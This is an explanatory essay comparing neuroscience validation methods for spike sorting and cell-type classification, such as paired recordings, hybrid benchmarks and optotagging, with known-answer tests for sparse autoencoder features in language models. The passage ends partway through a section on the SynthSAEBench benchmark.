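# Neuroscience validation standards applied to sparse features in AI models

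## Units, cell types and model features

Neuroscientists who record from a living brain usually measure voltages outside the cells and then have to work out which neurons produced them. Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of AI language models, have a similar problem. They can read every number inside a model, but the numbers mix many variables together, and the researchers want to identify those variables. In both fields, an algorithm takes in mixed signals and outputs a list of proposed components. These components may not exist, and neuroscientists have spent decades developing tests to check whether they do.

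### From voltages to neurons

A neuron signals by firing a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about two milliseconds when recorded from outside the cell. A thin probe in the brain carries rows of electrodes that pick up the spikes of nearby cells. On the probes covered in *SpikeForest, reproducible web-facing ground-truth validation of automated neural spike sorters* (2020), the electrodes sit 5 to 25 micrometres apart and take 10,000 to 30,000 readings a second. One recording can follow hundreds of cells, but each electrode picks up several at once, and the voltage trace has no labels showing which cell fired each spike. Ardelean and Portase (2025), in *A Study of Deep Clustering in Spike Sorting*, compare sorting spikes by cell to following one speaker at a noisy party.

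According to *How many neurons can we see with current spike sorting algorithms?* (2012), only the cells closest to the electrode tip produce spikes large enough to sort. Spikes from cells somewhat farther out still rise above the noise but look too similar to separate, so they usually end up together in a "multiunit" cluster. Cells beyond that range only add to the noise. A cell that fires very rarely can go undetected even when it is close.

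Spike sorting software tries to undo the mixing. Almost all modern sorters go through the same steps, according to *Opening the black box toward a modular approach to spike sorting* (Garcia, Halcrow and colleagues, 2026). The software first filters the signal, subtracts the noise that the channels share and, where the probe has moved in the tissue, tries to correct for the movement. Then it looks for candidate spikes, typically moments when the voltage drops past five times the median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the signal ordinarily varies. It cuts out a snippet of about two milliseconds around each candidate, which is 60 numbers per channel at 30,000 readings a second, and compresses these to about five. It then groups snippets with similar numbers into clusters. The average waveform of a cluster is its template, and each template stands for one supposed neuron.

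The last step, template matching, tries to rebuild the recording as a sum of templates, each placed at a particular moment, plus noise. This helps most when two neurons fire almost together, because their voltages add up to a shape that may resemble neither template. The widely used sorter described in *Spike sorting with Kilosort4* (Pachitariu, Sridhar and colleagues, 2024) finds the best-matching template, subtracts it from the recording and searches what remains, where the hidden spike may now show up. A complete set of templates would leave only noise. In practice, as Garcia and colleagues point out, the set is never fully accurate, and the software needs a rule for when to stop.

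The number of neurons in a recording is not known in advance, so Kilosort4 deliberately divides the spikes into too many clusters and then merges some of them. It keeps two clusters apart only if their spikes form two distinct peaks along the axis that separates them and their spike times look independent. The timing condition relies on the refractory period, the brief time after a spike when a neuron cannot fire again. If spikes from one cluster almost never fall right next to spikes from the other, the two clusters are probably one cell.

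Sorters still make two opposite mistakes. A merging error puts the spikes of several neurons into one unit, and a splitting error divides the spikes of one neuron among several units. Garcia and colleagues tell them apart on recordings where the true spikes of each neuron are known. They measure agreement, which is the number of spikes that a unit and a true neuron share divided by the number that appear in either. If a neuron fires 1,000 times and the sorter splits those spikes evenly into two units, each unit agrees 50% with the neuron. Garcia and colleagues call a unit redundant when it agrees more than 20% with a single neuron but less than the 80% required for a good match. A unit that agrees more than 20% with several neurons is overmerged, and one that reaches 20% with none is a false positive.

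Merging errors can be hard to see even with these definitions. If a unit contains 1,900 spikes from a busy neuron and 100 from a quiet one, it agrees 95% with the busy neuron and 5% with the quiet one. It therefore passes as a good match for the busy neuron, and the quiet one is lost. *Efficient and reliable spike sorting from neural recordings* (2025) warns about this sort of loss and notes that a merged unit's firing rate is the sum of its members' rates, which can distort later analysis.

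### From neurons to cell types

Sorting cells into types is also a clustering problem. The researcher measures each cell, turns the measurements into a list of numbers and uses an algorithm to group similar lists, so the resulting types depend on what was measured.

The largest efforts to define cell types use genes. Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, measured which genes were active in about 7 million cells from mouse brains and kept about 4 million after quality control. They clustered the cells, then used genes that regulate other genes to arrange the clusters into a hierarchy. The atlas has 34 classes, 338 subclasses, 1,201 supertypes and 5,322 clusters. They discarded clusters that didn't correspond to any kind of cell. Most of these came from debris or from "doublets", pairs of cells that the equipment had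 recorded as one.

In *An unsupervised map of excitatory neuron dendritic morphology*, Weis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2025) studied the shapes of 32,571 excitatory neurons from the mouse visual cortex, using a neural network to summarise each neuron's branching in 32 numbers. Earlier studies had divided such neurons into nine to nineteen types, but Weis and colleagues found mostly a continuum, with a few distinct groups in the deeper layers. They illustrate the difficulty of defining types with two bell curves centred at −1 and 1. When the curves are narrow, there are clearly two types. If the groups are equally large and the standard deviation reaches 1, the two peaks merge into one. It is then no longer useful to speak of two types, even though two processes generated the data and a clustering algorithm set to find two groups will still return two.

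Researchers also cluster cells by activity, for instance retinal cells by how they respond to light. *Identity crisis* (Yang, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) argues that shape, wiring, firing and developmental origin each describe a different aspect of a neuron and do not converge on one stable definition of a cell type. Classification by gene expression has not settled the question either. In the primary visual cortex, the number of excitatory types defined this way rose from 19 to 33 between 2016 and 2018. *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* (2020), a wiring map of the fruit fly brain, calls the exact line between one type and another "inherently subjective", depending on whether researchers prefer to group similar cells together or split them into separate types.

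### From activations to features

At each layer, a language model represents every word or piece of a word as a list of numbers, called an activation vector. Studying a single entry in this list, an artificial neuron, usually works badly. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

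One possible explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons, or direction in activation space. That space has only as many perpendicular directions as there are neurons, so the features' directions have to overlap, and features interfere with one another. The interference stays manageable as long as features are sparse, with only a few active on any given input.

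If the hypothesis is right, it should be possible to work backwards from the activations to the features, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to do so. It approximates an activation vector x as

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

where b is a fixed bias, each dⱼ is the decoder direction of one latent, and zⱼ is how active that latent is. An encoder computes the z values: it multiplies x by a learned matrix, adds another bias and sets negative results to zero. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small, on average over many activation vectors:

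loss = (squared distance between x and its reconstruction) + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The second term is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons using dictionaries of as many as 131,072 latents. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 73,728 latents on Google's Gemma-2-2B model, with roughly 80 to 320 active at a time.

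A toy case shows what the penalty does. Take a model with two neurons and an SAE with three latents, whose directions are d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). Let b = (0.5, 0.1) and x = (1.7, 1.7). Subtracting the bias leaves (1.2, 1.6). The SAE can rebuild this exactly with z₁ = 1.2 and z₂ = 1.6, or just as exactly with z₃ = 2 alone. The squared error is zero either way, but the activations sum to 2.8 in one case and 2 in the other, so with λ = 0.1 the loss is 0.28 against 0.20. Training therefore favours the single latent. (It also favours a value of z₃ that is slightly too small: at 1.95 the loss falls to 0.1975.)

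Even if the model had stored two features, one along each axis, and both were active, the single latent would still have the lower loss. So if the two features often occur together in about these proportions, training may assign a latent to the pair. A researcher who inspects that latent will then see one feature, although the model has two.

This design is called a ReLU SAE because its encoder uses ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero. Newer variants control sparsity in other ways, and Korznikov and colleagues compare several of them. TopK keeps the k most active latents for each input and switches off the rest. BatchTopK keeps an average of k latents per input across a batch, so a complicated input can have more active latents than a simple one. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and switches the latent off when its value is below that threshold. If the encoder produces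 2.0, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.5 for four latents, ReLU leaves three of them on, TopK with k = 1 leaves one, and JumpReLU with every threshold at 0.2 leaves two.

### How far the likeness goes

Template matching and the SAE use nearly the same equation, which describes a signal as a sum of a few items from a learned dictionary plus a remainder. Both are forms of blind source separation, which means separating overlapping sources without a list of what they are. *Advances in large-scale electrophysiology with high-density microelectrode arrays* (2025) applies the term to spike sorting. A Harvard team has also used a type of sparse autoencoder to break down the activity of biological neurons, as Ba (2025) describes in *Mechanistic Interpretability*. Ba asks whether the components extracted in that work, and by SAEs on language models, are the true ones.

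The number of sources is unknown in both problems, but the SAE user has to pick a dictionary size in advance, and this choice affects the result. Bricken and colleagues report feature splitting, in which several more specific latents in a larger dictionary replace a single latent from a smaller one. Korznikov and colleagues cite earlier work on two related faults. In feature absorption, a general latent fails to activate on certain cases because a more specific latent activates instead. In feature hedging, a dictionary with too few latents mixes correlated features together, which is close to a merging error.

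Neurons and latents are different kinds of components. A neuron is a physical cell that existed before anyone ran the sorter, and an experimenter can in principle check it by placing a second electrode against it. Its refractory period also gives the sorter a rule from outside the data for deciding which clusters to merge. Nobody has a comparable rule for latents. Sparsity is an assumption built into the training, and features are posited by a hypothesis about how models store information. If models only roughly fit that hypothesis, there may be no correct list of features to find. Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, and took no firm position.

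Cell types are a closer parallel to model features than units are, since the cells are physical but their grouping may not be. Splitting one neuron into two units is a mistake whatever the experiment is for, but splitting one latent into three finer ones is a mistake only if the model's own structure favors one level of detail. Researchers could disagree about that, as they do about fly cell types. Interpretability researchers have a large practical advantage over neuroscientists, because they can record every activation in the model without measurement noise and rerun the same input as often as they like.

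### What it means to call a feature real

Somebody who calls a feature real could be making any of three claims, and evidence for one may do little for the others.

The existence claim is that the structure exists whether or not anyone trains an SAE. For a spike-sorted unit, this means that a cell produced the spikes. Good reconstruction cannot establish this claim, because different sets of latents can reconstruct the same activations, as in the toy case above. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) stress in *Position* that mathematical guarantees of identifiability, meaning that the data and assumptions allow only one answer, concern what a method can recover and not which entities exist. Some researchers doubt that features need to meet this standard.

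The boundary claim is that the latent captures the whole structure and nothing else, and that its label is correct. A unit that contains three neurons fails this test, even though all three neurons exist. A latent labelled "legal language" that responds only to contracts also fails. Interpretability researchers often test a label by checking whether it predicts when the latent activates on new text. Joshi and colleagues accept this as evidence about when the latent is active, but not about what it does in the model.

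The remaining claim, the use claim, is that the model relies on the feature to produce its output. A model can carry information that its later layers don't use. Joshi and colleagues cite cases where researchers could read a property from the activations with high accuracy, but pushing the activations in the same direction did not reliably change the model's behaviour. When a push does change behaviour, it shows only that the intervention has an effect under the conditions tested. Without the intervention, some other mechanism may produce the behaviour.

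To test whether a component exists and where its boundaries lie, neuroscientists mainly run their method on data with a known answer, check its output against a property it never used, and see whether the same components appear in other runs and laboratories. They also use null controls, where the claimed structure is absent, to measure how often the method finds something anyway. To test whether the brain uses a component, they need perturbation experiments, in which they silence or drive the component and observe what changes.

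## Recordings in which the true neurons are known

The most direct way to test a spike sorter is to run it on a recording in which a neuron's firing times are already known and count the sorter's mistakes. Such recordings are hard to get. Neuroscientists make them by putting a second electrode on one of the neurons, adding artificial spikes to a real recording, or simulating the whole recording.

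### Paired, hybrid and simulated recordings

A paired recording combines an ordinary probe with a fine electrode that enters a single neuron or presses against it from outside. The fine electrode picks up that neuron's spikes strongly enough to give its firing times without sorting. Researchers then sort the probe's signal alone and check whether one of the resulting units has the same spike times.

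Making these recordings is slow, and each yields about one known neuron. *Ground truth recordings for validation of spike sorting algorithms*, a public dataset from the Institut de la Vision in France, contains recordings from mouse retina made with a grid of 252 electrodes spaced 30 micrometres apart, while a fine electrode followed one cell. No recording lasts longer than five minutes, and the 35.7 gigabytes of data give the true spikes of fewer than twenty cells. Even these spike times involve some judgement, because they come from a threshold on the fine electrode's signal that differs between recordings.

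Recording in a living animal is harder still. *SpikeForest, reproducible web-facing ground-truth validation of automated neural spike sorters*, by Magland, Jun and colleagues, describes a public benchmark that includes 29 paired recordings from awake, moving mice. To make them, researchers glued the second electrode onto the probe, about 20 micrometres away. In 93 older recordings from rats, Magland and colleagues had to cut out stretches spoiled by movement or injected current.

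To make a hybrid recording, researchers add spikes to a real recording at times they choose, copying the spike shapes from a library of templates. The background keeps its real noise, the overlapping spikes of other cells and any movement of the probe in the tissue. The added spikes have to shift along the probe with that movement, or they will not match the background. Researchers can add only a few artificial neurons to each recording, because too many would change the real background activity. To test a sorter on thousands of known neurons, they must make and sort hundreds of hybrid versions, so the main drawback is the computing time.

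In a simulated recording every spike is known, but adding biological detail takes more computing resources. The simplest simulations in SpikeForest add artificial waveforms to random noise. Others take spike shapes from detailed models of single neurons and place them at random times. *SpikeInterface, a unified framework for spike sorting* (2020) describes a ten-minute example of this kind with 250 neurons, 200 excitatory and 50 inhibitory, each firing at random and independently of the rest. The most detailed simulations connect model neurons with realistic branches into a working circuit and compute the voltage that each electrode would record. The data for one such study, *Spike sorting biases and information loss in a detailed cortical model*, take up 707 gibibytes, about twenty times as much as the retina recordings.

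### Scoring a sorter

SpikeForest counts a match when a unit has a spike within one millisecond of a true spike. Each true spike can match only once. True spikes without a match are misses, and spikes in the unit without a match are false spikes. From these counts come three scores:

accuracy = matches / (matches + misses + false spikes)

precision = matches / (matches + false spikes)

recall = matches / (matches + misses)

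Suppose a neuron fires 1,000 times and a unit contains 1,100 spikes, of which 900 match. That leaves 100 missed spikes and 200 false ones. Accuracy is 900/1,200, or 0.75. Precision is 900/1,100, or 0.82, and recall is 900/1,000, or 0.90. Accuracy is the same quantity as the agreement measure used to separate good matches from redundant and overmerged units.

Precision and recall help distinguish merging errors from splitting errors. If the sorter splits a neuron's 1,000 spikes into units of 700 and 300, the larger unit has perfect precision but a recall of 0.70. If it merges all 1,000 with 500 spikes from a neighbouring neuron, the unit has perfect recall but a precision of 0.67. Low precision can make two neurons appear to fire together, or make a neuron appear to respond to a stimulus, because the sorter mixed in spikes from another cell. Low recall mainly makes neurons look less active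 than they are, but it can also create false correlations.

For each known neuron, SpikeForest uses only the unit with the highest accuracy. It then averages over neurons, so a neuron that fires rarely counts as much as one that fires often. By default the average covers only neurons with a signal-to-noise ratio above 8, meaning that the peak of the average spike is more than eight times the typical size of the noise. SpikeForest also counts the neurons, whatever their signal-to-noise ratio, that a sorter found with an accuracy above 0.8.

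### SpikeForest

Magland and colleagues collected 650 recordings with about 35,000 known units from eleven laboratories and ran ten widely used sorters on them. They packaged each sorter with its software environment so that anyone could repeat the analysis, and they allowed no manual correction of the output. Earlier comparisons had mostly appeared in papers that introduced a new sorter, where the choice of test data could easily favour that sorter.

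No sorter was best overall. Four sorters (IronClust, KiloSort2, MountainSort4 and SpyKING CIRCUS) were each among the most accurate on at least six of the thirteen groups of recordings. MountainSort4 did particularly well on probes with few channels, and IronClust on simulated recordings and those with probe drift. KiloSort2 could accurately sort weaker spikes than the others could, though not those of every weak neuron.

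The ranking of sorters also depended on the score. SpyKING CIRCUS was among the best on ten groups by average accuracy but ranked much lower when Magland and colleagues counted neurons found with an accuracy above 0.8. KiloSort2 had a higher average accuracy than its predecessor KiloSort, but on simulated data KiloSort often found more neurons with an accuracy above 0.8. A laboratory that wants as many usable neurons as possible could therefore reasonably choose a different sorter than a laboratory that cares about average accuracy on strong signals.

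One group of recordings had no ground truth. Magland and colleagues included it because electrophysiologists asked for it, and they scored the sorters against three people's manual sorting of the same rat recording. MountainSort4 ranked first on this group, but this is weak evidence in its favour because its developers had used those recordings while building it.

The benchmark as a whole may also favor sorters that were tuned on it. The recordings are public, and the developers of at least four of the ten sorters used them to improve their programs. Magland and colleagues expect little bias from this, because it would be hard to fit 650 varied recordings by adjusting a few dozen settings. That argument is fair, but the recordings are probably less varied than it suggests, because they fall into thirteen groups, each from a single laboratory or simulator. A sorter could do well on all of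 them and still do badly on a probe or brain region that none of them covers.

Only about 0.5% of the 35,000 known units in SpikeForest come from real paired recordings. There are 174 original paired recordings, with about one known neuron each, and nearly all the other units come from simulations. One group of paired recordings had 15 known neurons, of which only 11 had spikes strong enough for any sorter to find. A single wrong split or merge could shift the average accuracy for that group by as much as 0.05, enough to decide which sorter came first.

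On the paired recordings, most sorters had much lower precision than recall, so their units tended to contain spikes from elsewhere. On simulated recordings, precision was often higher than recall. Magland and colleagues conclude that even sophisticated simulations may not yet reproduce the firing patterns and noise of real tissue. If so, testing a sorter only on simulations will underestimate how many spikes from elsewhere its units contain, and these spikes produce false correlations.

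SpikeForest also did not penalise false units, because it scored only the best match for each known neuron. A sorter that found ten known neurons perfectly would get full marks even if it also reported ninety units that corresponded to nothing. KiloSort2 produced the most false units on the simulated recordings, but these did not lower its published scores.

A paired recording can show that a sorter finds a neuron known to exist, but it cannot show that a given unit is false. As Magland and colleagues explained to the paper's reviewers, a unit that does not match the one known neuron may be spurious, or it may be a good recording of another cell. Simulated data avoid this problem because every spike is known. Researchers who have a list of units and want to know which ones are real mostly need a way to identify the false ones. Some laboratories use quality scores that need no ground truth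 for this purpose, though in SpikeForest's test the link between these scores and accuracy varied from sorter to sorter.

The reviewers also objected that the recordings last about ten minutes, while real experiments can run for hours. Magland and colleagues replied that ten minutes is usually enough, since even a neuron that fires once a second produces 600 spikes in that time. They then simulated recordings of 5 to 80 minutes and ran nine sorters on them. When the probe stayed still, accuracy stayed level as the recordings got longer. When the probe moved by 20 micrometres over 80 minutes, accuracy generally fell with length, and only IronClust, KiloSort and KiloSort2 mostly kept their accuracy. The SpikeForest averages therefore probably overstate how accurate most of the sorters are in long experiments.

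### The Allen Institute's hybrid benchmark

SpikeForest has not kept up with newer sorters. In *Efficient and reproducible pipelines for spike sorting large-scale electrophysiology data*, Buccino, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) instead used hybrid recordings to compare Kilosort4 with Kilosort2.5, the version their institute, the Allen Institute for Neural Dynamics, had been using.

They started from 36 real recordings made with Neuropixels 1.0 and 60 made with Neuropixels 2.0, two generations of a widely used needle-shaped probe. They added ten artificial neurons to each recording, and did this five times with a new random choice of neurons each time. This gave 1,800 known neurons for the older probe and 3,000 for the newer one.

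The spike shapes came from libraries of 2,183 and 5,694 templates that other researchers had measured with real probes. Buccino and colleagues scaled each shape to between 50 and 200 microvolts and gave each neuron random firing times at an average of 15 spikes a second. They estimated how the tissue had moved during the recording and shifted the injected spikes accordingly. A detected spike counted as a match only if it fell within 0.2 milliseconds of the true one, a narrower window than SpikeForest's. They scored every unit that the sorters returned, without manual cleaning.

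Kilosort4 did better on all three scores with both probes. The table gives the size of each improvement as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual scores.

| Improvement of Kilosort4 over Kilosort2.5 | Neuropixels 1.0 | Neuropixels 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.276 | 0.408 |
| Precision | 0.272 | 0.232 |
| Recall | 0.319 | 0.415 |

By the usual convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The improvement is moderate, but with thousands of known neurons there is little doubt that it is real. It was largest for neurons with a signal-to-noise ratio below 10, which are harder to detect. For neurons that both programs found, Kilosort4 tended to recover more of the true spikes but also to include slightly more false ones. Kilosort4 took almost twice as long to run.

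The raw counts better show how much sorters still need to improve. Kilosort2.5 matched 3,046 of the 4,800 injected neurons (63%) with an accuracy of at least 0.2, and Kilosort4 matched 3,652 (76%). That is a very low threshold, and even Kilosort4 failed to reach it for about a quarter of the neurons.

Buccino and colleagues used the same method to check whether compressing the recordings makes sorting less accurate. They shrank the files to about a seventh of their original size with an audio compression program that discards some detail, then sorted them with Kilosort4. Results for the older probe barely changed. For the newer one, accuracy dropped slightly, but Kilosort4 on the most compressed files still beat Kilosort2.5 on the originals. This is a good use of ground truth because it isolates the effect of one processing step. However, it takes a lot of computing. Comparing the two sorters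 on the older probe took about 14 hours on many machines at once, and would have taken an estimated 36 days on one.

The injected neurons are still not quite like real ones. They fire at random, whereas real neurons tend to fire in step with their neighbours. Buccino and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they did not match the templates to each recording's brain region. Nobody has yet tested whether more realistic injections would change the scores. The test can also be circular, since a sorter gains an unfair advantage if it corrects for movement in the same way as the software that placed the spikes.

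Every template in the library comes from a unit that somebody has already sorted, so a kind of neuron that sorters always miss will be absent from both the library and the injected spikes. The benchmark can therefore show only how well a program finds neurons like those already found. And since only ten neurons per recording are known, an unmatched unit could be spurious or could be one of the real cells in the background, as in a paired recording.

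### The neurons that sorters miss

Anatomy gives a rough idea of how many neurons never appear in the results. *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques* (2015) cites paired recordings from rat hippocampus in which a neuron's spikes were visible up to 50 micrometres from the electrode. About a hundred neurons should lie within that distance, but studies with a single electrode usually report fewer than ten.

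Some of the missing cells may be damaged or almost silent, but spike sorting also misses cells whose spikes were recorded. In *How many neurons can we see with current spike sorting algorithms?*, Pedreira and colleagues simulated single-electrode recordings with up to 20 neurons whose spikes were all present in the data. The number of correctly identified neurons levelled off at 8 to 10 as they added more. In the crowded recordings, neurons with low firing rates were twice as likely to be missed as those with high rates.

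Probes with hundreds of electrodes do better, though it is hard to say by how much. *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons* (2021) reports that probes in mouse visual cortex found an average of 116 units each of the type that includes most excitatory cells. If a probe picks up signals from every cell within 50 micrometres, the sorter found about 42,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, a little under half the known density of about 90,000 excitatory cells. The true share is probably lower, because the 116 units were counted before any quality check and some could be fragments or mixtures.

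A detailed simulation gives a much lower figure. In *Spike sorting biases and information loss in a detailed cortical model* (2024), Laquitaine and colleagues simulated recordings from a piece of cortex with many kinds of neuron and ran modern sorters on them. The sorters isolated only about 10% of the neurons within 50 micrometres of the probe.

Laquitaine and colleagues then showed the simulated circuit various stimuli and tested how well the sorted activity could distinguish them. The sorters were more likely to isolate some neurons than others, depending on a neuron's firing rate, how far its spike spread, whether it was excitatory or inhibitory, and which layer it was in. These biases cut the ability to tell stimuli apart by nearly half, while the small number of isolated neurons made no difference by itself. A list of units can thus consist largely of real neurons and still give a misleading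 picture of the circuit, and neither a good accuracy score nor a low count of false units would reveal this.

The 10% figure depends on how closely the simulation resembles real cortex, and the SpikeForest results give some reason for caution. But the anatomical estimate supports the same conclusion and relies on different assumptions.

### Ground truth for cell types

Neuroscientists use a separate source of ground truth, called optotagging, to identify the type of cell that produced the spikes, because even correct spike sorting does not reveal cell type. They breed mice in which cells of one genetic type make a light-sensitive protein, then shine light into the brain while recording. Cells with the protein fire almost immediately, so a unit that reliably responds to the light should belong to the tagged type.

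The main difficulty is that neurons excite each other. A cell without the protein may fire because a tagged cell has just sent it a signal. Researchers often use timing to rule this out, because a direct response should come sooner than one that passes through a synapse, the junction between two neurons. *A deep learning strategy to identify cell types across species* (Beau, Herzfeld and colleagues, 2025) tested whether timing is enough in the cerebellum, a part of the brain with a few well-known cell types arranged in clear layers.

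Beau and colleagues accepted a neuron only if it responded to the light within 10 milliseconds and kept responding after they applied drugs that block synapses. Since the drugs might not have reached every depth, they looked for evidence that the block had worked where each neuron lay. This could be another neuron at the same depth or deeper that had lost its response to light, or one whose firing had changed markedly, usually by becoming more regular. In one experiment, six neurons responded quickly enough to count as tagged. Three stopped responding once the drugs took effect, two lay at depths where the researchers could not confirm the block, and one passed.

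Across 188 recordings in two laboratories, 3,652 neurons passed the initial quality checks, and 97 of these met the full standard for direct activation. Another 28 responded within 10 milliseconds but stopped responding when the drugs blocked the synapses, so other cells must have been driving them. If Beau and colleagues had relied on timing alone, 28 of 125 labels (22%) would have been unsupported. A stricter time limit would not have solved the problem, because some indirect responses came after only 2, 3 or 5 milliseconds.

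Genetic tagging can also fail, because some mouse lines make the light-sensitive protein in cells outside the intended type. The problem was worst in the line used to tag Golgi cells, a type of inhibitory neuron. Beau and colleagues therefore also checked which layer of the cerebellum each unit came from, and discarded 14 units whose layer was unclear.

Purkinje cells, the large output neurons of the cerebellar cortex, produce frequent "simple" spikes and occasional "complex" ones, and each complex spike stops the simple spikes for 10 to 50 milliseconds. A pair of units that shows this pause can be identified as a Purkinje cell from the recording alone, without using light, and Beau and colleagues added 62 such cells. The final library held 202 units: 69 sets of Purkinje simple spikes, 58 of complex spikes, 27 molecular layer interneurons (inhibitory cells of the outer layer), 18 Golgi cells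 and 30 mossy fibres, which carry signals into the cerebellum. Granule cells, which are tiny and densely packed, are missing. In 82 recordings aimed at them, only three units passed the quality checks.

### A classifier trained on tagged cells

Optotagging works routinely only in mice and can label just one or two cell types at a time. Beau and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on the library to recognise cell types in ordinary recordings. The network receives the average shape of a unit's spike, a summary of its firing pattern at different firing rates, and the layer it came from. Two other networks, trained beforehand on large amounts of unlabelled data, reduce the shape and the firing pattern to ten numbers each, which helps keep the classifier from memorising a library of only 202 examples. The classifier outputs a probability for each of the five labels, and these add up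 to 1.

Beau and colleagues tested the classifier by training it on 201 units and having it predict the label of the one left out. They did this for every unit, with ten random starting points each time, and averaged the ten results. They accepted a label only if its average probability was at least about twice that of the runner-up. For example, a unit with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.25 would be labelled, because the ratio is 2.4, but one with 0.50 and 0.30 would not, because the ratio is 1.7.

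With this rule, the classifier labelled 78% of the Golgi cells and 74% of the molecular layer interneurons, all of them correctly. It labelled more than 90% of the units in the other three groups and got nearly all of those right. Even without the rule, accuracy stayed above 90% for every type.

However, the perfect scores come from only about 14 Golgi cells and 20 interneurons. Classifying 14 out of 14 cells correctly is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true error rate of almost 20%. The classifier also has to divide its probability among five cell types, so for a cell of any other type, such as a granule cell, the best possible output is a probability spread across the five.

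Beau and colleagues also trained a version on all the light-activated units, including those that had not passed the drug test. It performed worse, so the extra effort to get clean labels was worthwhile. They also trained a classifier on spike shapes from brain slices, where cells are much easier to identify, but it failed on recordings from living animals because the shapes were too different. Ground truth from an easier setting may therefore not carry over to the setting of interest, even for the same types of cell.

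Earlier attempts to identify cerebellar cells from chosen features of their spikes had not been robust across laboratories. Beau and colleagues put the classifier to a harder test by running it on recordings from other laboratories and another species, in which experts had already labelled the cells. The recordings came from mice and monkeys, and the two laboratories had used different probes and studied different regions of the cerebellum. When the classifier's confidence was high enough to assign a label, that label matched the experts' for almost every unit in both species.

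The strength of this evidence depends on the cell type. For Purkinje cells, the pause after a complex spike establishes the true identity in monkeys as well as mice, and the classifier's labels matched it. For the other types, the classifier was compared with expert opinion. The experts probably relied on much the same evidence as the classifier (spike shape, firing pattern and location), so both could make the same mistake. Their agreement shows that the classifier can reproduce skilled human judgement in a species it was never trained on, but it does not independently confirm that a monkey cell labelled "Golgi" is a Golgi cell.

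Beau and colleagues do not expect the classifier to work outside the cerebellum, because neurons elsewhere have different spikes and firing patterns. Other regions would need their own tagged libraries. Researchers also cannot yet match these labels to cell types defined by gene sequencing. The probe leaves no mark on the cells it records, so nobody can find a cell afterwards and see which of the thousands of genetic clusters it belongs to.

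## Known-answer tests for sparse features

Nobody has a list of the true features in a language model, so interpretability researchers test SAEs in settings where they know the right answer. They generate artificial activations from features they chose, write a program directly into a network's weights, train models on board games, or work out by hand which variables a language model needs for one narrow task. Researchers can be less certain that they are checking against the right answer in settings that are closer to a real language model.

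### Artificial activations

Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each activation was the sum of about 20 of these directions, each scaled by a random strength. They then trained four kinds of SAE on the results: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. (A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct its input with only its first few latents, then again with larger and larger groups, which pushes general features towards the front of the dictionary.) Every SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, which were the correct numbers for this data but are unknown for a real model.

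Korznikov and colleagues measured recovery by the cosine similarity between each true direction and the closest decoder direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 if the SAE rebuilds every activation perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always predicting the average activation.

In the first version of the test, all features were equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three SAEs recovered almost none, although their explained variance was about 0.67. BatchTopK matched, with a similarity above 0.8, only 3 of the 3,200 directions. In the second version, feature frequencies varied widely, as they seem to in real models, from about one input in 16 to one in 300,000. All four SAEs reached an explained variance of 0.71, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features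 and the others 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

TopK's near-perfect score in the first version shows that the data contained enough information to find the features, which the other three SAEs failed to do. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because its fixed limit of 20 latents per input allows fewer alternative solutions. They do not recommend TopK for language models on this basis, because they regard its lead as an artifact of the simple setup. On Gemma-2-2B, TopK SAEs with randomly frozen parts stayed competitive with fully trained ones.

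TopK's recovery also depends on its settings. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites an experiment with 128 known features. TopK recovered 98.4% of them with 20 active latents but only 23.4% with 50.

### Good reconstruction from the wrong directions

Training rewards an SAE for a close sum, whichever latents make it up, and in a crowded space many different sums come close.

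A rough calculation suggests that a dictionary containing none of the true features could still reconstruct most activations well. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest to an arbitrary vector will typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.34 with it, and so account for 0.34², or about 12%, of its squared length. That part can be subtracted and the search repeated on what remains. If every round does as well as the first, 20 rounds leave 0.88²⁰, or about 8%, of the squared length unexplained. An ordinary SAE cannot search step by step like this, because its encoder picks all the latents at once, but it can adjust its directions during training to improve the fit.

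Unequal feature frequencies make the problem worse. The training loss is an average over inputs, so a feature that appears once in 300,000 inputs barely affects it. With the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common tenth of the features account for about 63% of all feature occurrences. An SAE can get a respectable explained variance from these features alone while missing most of the others.

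These results agree with older mathematics. Korznikov and colleagues note that finding the right dictionary is computationally hard in general, and that under weak assumptions the data may not determine a unique one. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) shows that some solutions have zero reconstruction error and still recover no true features. It proposes fixing some latents to known directions, but this helps only where such directions are available.

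### SynthSAEBench and feature absorption

The features in this experiment occurred independently of each other, which is unrealistic. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a public benchmark with more structure. It has 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some tend to occur together, and 10,880 are arranged in trees, where a child feature can be active only when its parent is. For example, "golden retriever" would be a child of "dog", which would be a child of "animal".

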